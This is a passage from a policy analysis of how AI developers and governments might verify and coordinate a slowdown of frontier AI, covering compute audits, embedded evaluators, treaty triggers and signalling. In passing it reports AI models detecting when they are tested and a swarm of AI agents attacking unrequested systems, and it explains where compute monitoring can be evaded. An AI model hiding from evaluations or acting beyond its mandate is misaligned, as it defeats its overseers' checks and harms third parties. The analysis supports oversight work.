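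*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that controls both chips and research, because limits on chips alone would leave developers free to make progress with better algorithms. The parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop the development of superintelligence outside the treaty.

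*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. If each layer independently missed half of all breaches, all six would miss fewer than 2%. But the chips in a secret data centre could lack both the security features and the devices, leaving only the three layers that rely on people, which together would miss 12.5%.

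Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Governments would declare how many they had and where, and inspectors would compare this with manufacturers' sales records and check the chips on site. A count can reveal that chips are missing, but not until inspectors make the next one. Chips need no conversion before use, so missing ones can run in a secret data centre as soon as someone installs them.

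The draft treaty covers clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, but many useful experiments need less. Peter Barnett, whom Scher cites, found that developers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so counting chips works better against large training runs than against research.

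Auditing a declared data centre can show whether its chips are doing forbidden work. The chips could produce signed records of their activity, while separate devices monitored the traffic between them and measured their power use. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the recorded work on their own computers. If they reran 1% of it and a secret training run required falsifying 300 pieces of work, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Continuous audits could expose a large run within days, but many of the necessary devices still need development and testing. Audits also reveal nothing about data centres that inspectors don't suspect exist.

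Training records can expose secret research indirectly. Developers may secretly test an idea on a few chips but then want a large, monitored cluster to exploit it. If they have to submit their code before each large run, reviewers can look for unfamiliar methods and block the run. By then the research may be years old, and a project with a large secret cluster would escape the check.

Inspectors could also check what data a developer used for training, but the methods for proving this are not ready. Tests of finished models may reveal unexplained improvements, but these are weak evidence of a breach because researchers cannot predict precisely how capable a model should be, and models can increasingly detect tests.

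Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays financial whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The formula for leaks from an embargo applies here too, except that these leaks help the inspectors. If each member of a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given month, a project with 200 people has a 70% chance of exposure within six months, while one with 20 people has an 11% chance.

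Some tips come years after the breach. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for four years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Inspectors can schedule interviews instead of waiting for someone to come forward, but witnesses can lie and polygraphs are unreliable. Automation will weaken all these methods, because a project that uses AI systems in place of researchers has fewer people who might talk.

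Limits on research require closer supervision. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including full-time auditors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors could notice suspicious work within days, but only at organisations they know about. Companies could also register research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental breaches and make it harder to pass off a deliberate breach as a mistake.

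A ban could discourage much of this research even without good detection. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. At 10%, five years would still allow six months' worth of research at the old pace. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

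### Whether counting compute still works

Many of these checks depend on large data centres being hard to hide, as does Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a joint pause. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion, the reasoning behind Plan A is that developers can safely publish better algorithms if governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. The draft treaty would instead restrict research on such algorithms. Plan A requires less policing of researchers, but it becomes dangerous if a small, hidden cluster can exploit what they publish.

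In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ as its threshold, so a rule based only on that number would miss some very capable models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

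A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months at 40% of their theoretical speed. A run of 10²⁵ would need about 3,200 for the same period. The larger cluster would be hard to hide from satellites and electricity records, but the smaller one could fit in an ordinary warehouse. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after three years about 1,200 chips could match the result that first required 32,000. A fixed threshold would then miss a growing number of dangerous projects, even if inspectors correctly counted every chip above it.

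Monitoring compute may still slow a secret project. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but not necessarily the strongest. If the strongest took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new algorithms have since cut the requirement to a third, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Another participant concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so its pause could not last as long. That conclusion seems to fit the figures better than the view that monitoring compute has become useless. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

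Inspectors could also measure what a model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But pretraining loss misses improvements from the second stage, when developers train the model on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model, so they could not use this measure to find a secret project.

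### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

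The first major assessment with this kind of access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

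Outsiders could not fully check this estimate from the published report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Coe and Vaynman's problem thus arises between companies as well as states, since evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it compete.

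Access revealed something that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described a private version in which the company was less certain and considered a factor above two plausible. Using one of the indicators in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97.

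OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays in publication.

Neither company's arrangement was designed to police a pause, for which a delay in publication would matter much more. METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, 12 weeks later. In Gan's example, a 12-week delay would use up almost a quarter of the response window at the start of a pause and about half of the window two years later. Evaluators who already work inside a company could raise an alarm sooner, but only if their contracts let them warn governments or the other developers before publishing.

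## Triggers: agreeing in advance when to act

An evaluator's warning does little good if developers then spend months arguing about what to do. Parties can settle this beforehand by agreeing on a trigger, a condition under which they must act. The condition may be that enough parties have joined, as when a treaty takes effect only after a certain number of states have ratified it. It may be a level of danger, such as a rise in temperature or a score on a test of AI capabilities. It may also be what others have done, as when a company promises to match its rivals' precautions. Unlike a fixed date, a trigger can respond to events, but only if the parties can agree on whether the condition has been met.

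### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined a trigger with a date. It would take legal effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it by then. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after ratifications reached both thresholds. By the deadline, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it, accounting for about 82% of consumption, so it took effect on schedule.

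Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members after a year, and later to stop exporting to them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explained how trade restrictions and a minimum number of members can change countries' incentives. An example with invented figures shows how.

Suppose ten identical countries face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to cut a harmful gas. Each cut costs the country that makes it 3 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1. Cutting therefore leaves a country 2 worse off whatever the others do, so nobody cuts, although each would gain 7 if all ten did.

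Now suppose that countries sign a treaty to make the cut and stop trading with non-members, and that each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 1. If k countries have joined, an outsider gains k from their cuts and loses k in trade, for a net of 0. A member with k fellow members gains k + 1 from the cuts, loses 3 by making its own and loses 9 − k in trade, for a net of 2k − 11.

| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
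|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −11 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 7 |

The trade ban has turned the dilemma into an assurance game, because a country now wants to join if at least six others do, and not otherwise. Going first would still be ruinous, but the treaty can remove that risk by taking effect only once seven countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early is not bound until six others have ratified too, and by then it gains from being a member, so ratifying can never leave it worse off than refusing.

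A minimum membership requirement can also work without a trade ban, but only if it requires every country to join. If the treaty needs all ten countries, any refusal leaves everyone with 0, so each has a reason to ratify. If it needs only seven, each member gets 4 and each outsider gets 7, so every country will try to be one of the three outsiders.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) credits the trade restrictions with enforcing the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. But it also helped that industry found substitutes for most uses of the chemicals, and that from 1990 rich countries paid much of what it cost poorer ones to switch. The protocol's success is therefore good evidence for the combination, but weaker evidence for the trade restrictions alone.

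### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed it that day. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, lists their positions in its tables.

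| Position | Required states |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 states |
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Support from states outside this group does not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed it, and CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced the 179th ratification in July 2026, by Tonga, which is not on the list of 44.

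The main objection to such a rule is that it gives every required party a veto. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. A required state can also hold out for something in return, or resent being listed. India refused to sign partly because the treaty made Indian ratification a condition without India's consent.

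Refusals can also influence one another. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification in 1999, and some of the other required states have tied their decisions to the American one. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. No required state has ratified since Indonesia in February 2012, so Russia's revocation lowered the count. The treaty's members hold regular conferences on bringing it into force, but these cannot waive the rule. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs could only express regret at the lack of progress and urge the remaining nine states to ratify.

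The negotiators used a list because a test ban without the United States, Russia and China would mostly have bound states that had no plans to test. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could start without some countries because every tonne of chemicals that members gave up helped the ozone layer. Each nuclear power also worried about particular rivals, so requiring only a minimum number of members would not have reassured it. A shorter list might have met this concern with fewer vetoes, although those three countries would have been on almost any version.

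The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. The CTBTO had certified 293 of its planned 321 monitoring stations by the end of 2025, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, and the restraint remains voluntary. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*. A partial agreement on AI could also fund inspectors and build habits of restraint before it bound anyone, but it would not give a developer much assurance about its closest rival.

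### Danger levels in the laboratory

Parties can also agree to act before a danger reaches a certain level. Economists have tested this with games in which a group must pay enough into a common fund to avoid a disaster that would hurt every member.

For their 2012 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students in Germany and put them in groups of ten, with ten groups under each of four conditions. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

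| Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. Only four of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four suffered the loss.

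The prices explain the difference. Suppose a student knows that the threshold is 150 and expects the others to buy 135 chips. The student's fifteenth chip costs €1 and prevents a loss of €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for the €1 spent, while the group as a whole gets back €2. The uncertain threshold therefore turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all bought every chip, but each student does better by not buying the expensive ones. The cheap chips alone take the group only to 100, where the loss is still certain.

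More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

This holds if R is at most 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten and with ten groups per condition.

| Threshold (chips) | What an expensive chip is worth to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
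|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the formula predicts. The other six groups that faced a range of 145–155 each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while every group that faced 140–160 suffered the loss. The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those of 2012 so closely that the two papers probably share those groups, and these results should not count as independent evidence.

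### Late warnings

The students in those games made a single decision. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), 300 students played ten rounds in groups of six and could see after each round what everyone had given. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in every round. If the fund fell short of the threshold, they lost 90% of the money they had left.

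All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from €0 to €240, only two groups in ten contributed €120, whether middle values were more likely or all values were equally likely. In two other conditions, the students also did not know how likely each value was. One group in ten reached €120 in the first of these conditions, and none did in the second. Early contributions mattered a great deal in both. In the second, the group that contributed least put in €6 in the first round and €26 overall, while the group that contributed most put in €14 in the first round and €118 overall.

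An early warning might help a group by narrowing the range of possible thresholds while there is still time to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in a similar game with 240 people, in ten groups of six per condition. Nine of ten groups reached a threshold known to be $120, but only three of ten contributed that much when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. A surprise warning after the fifth round that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised this to four of ten groups, and one that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised it to seven, although with so few groups even the larger increase could be due to chance.

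A warning may also show that the danger is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, using 750 people in groups of five, with 25 groups per condition. Each player had 40 tokens and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds.

| Threshold at the start (tokens) | Threshold after a surprise warning | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
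|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No warning | 100% | Not relevant |
| 50–150 | No warning | 80% | Not relevant |
| 150 | No warning | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | No warning | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150 | 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150 | 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Players gave much more after the warnings, but most groups still fell short of 150. They had little room to catch up, because a group exactly on course for 100 tokens had given 50 by the halfway point and could then reach 150 only if all five players gave the maximum in every remaining round. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed 150 tokens, more than a third failed to give them.

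### How far students can stand for states

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their students that the game was about the climate, and they argue that the results apply wherever a group has to stay on the safe side of a threshold, as in overfishing. The incentives should carry over, but the figures do not, because the limit of 15.8 chips depends on prices the experimenters chose. Nobody can convert it into degrees of warming or points on an AI test. Hurlstone and colleagues urge similar caution about their tokens.

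Governments are in some ways worse placed than the students. They differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, they answer to voters and legislatures, and they often dispute whether a threshold exists. The students had equal resources, simple rules and no reason to doubt the experimenter. They also played for small sums, about €13 each on average in the 2011 experiment, so being generous cost them little.

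In other respects, governments have an advantage over the students because they can inspect each other and penalise a party that falls short. Seeing what others do also seems to help. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups facing a wide range had about a 42% chance of avoiding disaster in the ten-round games, compared with almost none in the single-decision games. The two kinds of game differed in other ways, so repetition may not fully explain the gap. The experiments are best read as evidence about the direction of an effect, and they give no basis for predicting how likely a particular treaty is to succeed.

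The same difficulty arises for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a system would cause a catastrophe. Governments could set a precise limit, such as one on the compute used for training, but the true threshold would remain uncertain. Each developer would know that going slightly over the limit was unlikely to cause the disaster. A penalty, such as cutting off the chip supply of any developer that exceeded the limit, could make up for this by imposing a large loss at a known point, wherever the true danger lay. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate, and recommend enforcement like that of the Montreal Protocol.

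### Lead time

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. If a capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months to start, the capability will have grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

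A realistic value for L is 18 months. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress that is still a discussion draft, would take that long to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. In 18 months, time horizons would double five times, a 32-fold increase. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that level were the trigger, the response would begin when models could manage tasks of 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

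| Time before the response starts | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

The right-hand column uses roughly the doubling time that METR estimated in early 2025. A government that had used that estimate to plan an 18-month response would have set its trigger more than five times too high. Slow reporting delays action further. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks to appear, and horizons now grow about 1.7-fold in that time.

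These figures describe the length of tasks, and danger may not grow in proportion. A model that can do 32 times as much work unaided may be only slightly more dangerous in one field and far more dangerous in another, for example if it can now complete the last difficult step in making a weapon. A government would need to test for such abilities separately and estimate how fast each is improving.

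The 18 months would also run from the passage of the law, so the calculation mainly shows how much time would be lost by waiting for a trigger before preparing to respond. If Congress passed the law first, officials could hire evaluators, write rules and rehearse decisions before any trigger was reached, and a later response might take only weeks. A lower trigger would also give governments more time, but it would cause more false alarms, and after a few of those they might be slow to act on a real one.

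### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers can make their promises conditional on each other. But if each of five developers promises to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep their promises without anyone pausing. They need a separate trigger, such as a minimum number of signatures and a date.

Some safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable, have also included conditions for relaxing those precautions. Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

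OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause with tighter limits. The company could reduce its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

Such a clause is reasonable for one company, since strict safeguards on its own model prevent little harm if an equally capable model is available without them. But if several companies adopt it and each stays only slightly more careful than its least careful rival, that rival sets the standard for the rest. As with the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one company drops its safeguards grows with the number of companies. OpenAI's limits would slow a general decline in safeguards, but they depend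 on the company's own judgement of its rivals and of the added risk. Mistakes are likely because outsiders can test a released model but see little of how a company protects the systems it uses internally.

Anthropic had also promised not to train or release more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, which could have required it to pause alone. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that a pause by careful developers would let the least careful set the pace, that one company could not achieve the strongest security measures by itself, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger level.

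The last of these reasons fits the threshold experiments, in which people stopped cooperating once they no longer knew where the danger lay. One critic of the change, METR's policy director Chris Painter, told *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns against, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

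In the assurance game, a company that pauses alone does worse than one that carries on, so rivals had reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause. But the old commitment at least gave outsiders a definite event to watch for and made it embarrassing for the company to ignore it. A promise that lapses under competition gives no protection during a race, when people most need it.

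Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development applies only if every highly capable competitor can show that its risks are contained. This condition has the same weakness as the test-ban treaty's list, because any one competitor can block it. If each of four rivals independently had a 90% chance of meeting it, there would be a 66% chance that all four did and a 95% chance that at least three did. A rule closer to Montreal's could require only that developers who together control, say, four-fifths of the world's AI compute meet the condition. It would be safe only if the remaining developers were too far behind to catch up before the others could respond.

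## Signalling: showing willingness to hold back

A developer's promise to match its rivals' precautions reassures them only if they believe it. They cannot see what its leaders want, so they have to infer it from what the developer says and does. Signalling means acting so that others can infer one's intentions. Some signals require no sacrifice, so a developer that intends to race can send them as easily as one that wants to pause. Others require a greater sacrifice from a developer that does not mean them, which makes them harder to fake.

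### When talk is enough

Announcing a pause can help developers coordinate in the assurance game. Under the payoffs used earlier, a developer gets 4 if everyone pauses and 3 if it carries on while the others pause, so if the others believe its announcement and pause, it does better by keeping its word. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a weakness in this argument. A developer that has already decided to carry on also wants the others to pause, because it gets 3 if they do and 2 if they don't. It would make the same announcement, so the others can't tell from the announcement what it has decided.

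People often believe such announcements anyway. When Russell Cooper and colleagues tested a game of this kind in 1992, pairs almost always reached the better outcome if both players could first announce what they would do, but did so less reliably if only one could.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that believes its rival's promise gets 4 by carrying on and only 3 by pausing, so the promise gives it no reason to pause. Laboratory subjects do cooperate more in this game after talking, perhaps because they dislike breaking their word. A company with billions of dollars at stake cannot be counted on to show the same reluctance.

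In practice, a developer may not know which kind of rival it faces. Suppose it has the assurance payoffs and thinks there is a 60% chance that its only rival has them too and will pause, and a 40% chance that the rival is a racer, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The developer needs to be two-thirds sure that the rival will pause before it pauses itself, so it carries on. If both kinds of rival say they will pause, hearing this leaves the estimate at 60%.

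Now suppose there is a signal that every willing rival sends but only half of racers do. A developer that receives it should raise its estimate to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

That is enough for it to pause. A signal can therefore be useful even if some racers fake it.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A party can sink costs by doing something that is expensive at once, whatever happens later, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands, so that it suffers only if it breaks its word, as a president does by making a promise that voters would punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this also made war more likely because backing down was harder.

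Sunk costs do not always distinguish developers willing to pause from racers. With one rival, being believed raises a willing developer's payoff from 2 to 4, because both then pause. It raises a racer's from 1 to 4, because the racer carries on while the other pauses. If both types measure payoffs on the same scale, the racer would give up as much as 3 for a convincing signal and the willing developer only 2, so any sunk cost large enough to deter the racer would also deter the willing developer. A sunk cost can distinguish them only if it hurts a racer more, as a long delay might if racers value speed more highly.

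Tying hands avoids this problem. A developer that promises to pause and then carries on incurs a penalty t, provided its rival has kept its own promise. A willing developer loses nothing by accepting this penalty. A racer gets 4 − t by cheating and 3 by pausing, so a penalty above 1 makes even a racer keep its word. If the penalty applied whether or not the rival had kept its promise, a penalty above 2 would make a willing developer go on pausing after its rival had cheated. Someone also has to detect the breach and impose the penalty, so this kind of signal depends on verification.

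### The July statement

Anthropic described something close to an assurance game in June 2026. As Quartz (2026) reported, the company argued that a pause by one lab would change who led the field but would not start the wider deliberation it thought necessary. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

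The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. An early version carried 1,171 signatures. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not yet ask for a slowdown, and no company promised one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

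The signatories of the statement risked little, since employees are unlikely to suffer for signing something their chief executive has also signed. The statement also bound nobody. But the staff of each company learned from it that many people at rival companies shared their concern, which is useful in an assurance game.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

The chief executives went further in September. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet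 within six to 12 months.

His plan had three steps, which he said need not come in strict order:

1. Every frontier company admits outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
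3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, but he did not propose a halt to training. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also argued that democracies acting alone should slow down by no more than the American lead, because a longer delay would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "pull ahead", as Berkowitz quotes him.

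The essay ranks possible agreements with rival states by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require developers to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly under a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be harder still.

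Talk may be nearly enough for the first of these, since neither government gains much from letting people make biological weapons with AI. The speed limit is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares it with Cold War limits on missiles. If he is right, a government that kept to the limit while its rival broke it would lose less, so it would need less confidence in that rival. But small differences in speed compound. If two countries start level and one doubles its capabilities every six months while the other doubles them every four, the second is four times as capable after two years.

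The replies that Saturday were much less specific than the essay. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct and that the details needed "working through." None of these replies included a rate of progress, a starting date or a condition for slowing down. Altman soon made one concrete promise, to admit outside evaluators as Anthropic was doing.

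| Signal | Cost at the time | Cost of going back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees sign the July statement | Very little | Very little, because it promises no action |
| Chief executives agree with the essay | Very little | Some embarrassment |
| OpenAI decides not to go public in 2026 | Delayed access to public investors | None after the end of the year |
| A company admits outside evaluators | Staff time and some risk to its secrets | Evaluators or the press could expose it |

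OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale, which Altman announced the same weekend, is the clearest sunk cost. He said the company had too much safety work to do. But a company might delay a share sale for other reasons, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI will slow its research.

Self-interest could also explain the endorsements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and a company that has fallen behind can gain if the leaders slow down and it does not. Companies in either position might therefore have endorsed the essay even if they were insincere. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, in effect demanded a signal that required more sacrifice. He dared OpenAI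 and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, their calls for a slowdown would look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They seek an injunction and triple damages.

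Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that make the same decision independently do not break it. Plaintiffs in collusion cases often rely on private emails or witnesses to prove an agreement. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint against the AI slowdown pact relies on executives' public statements and press reports. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

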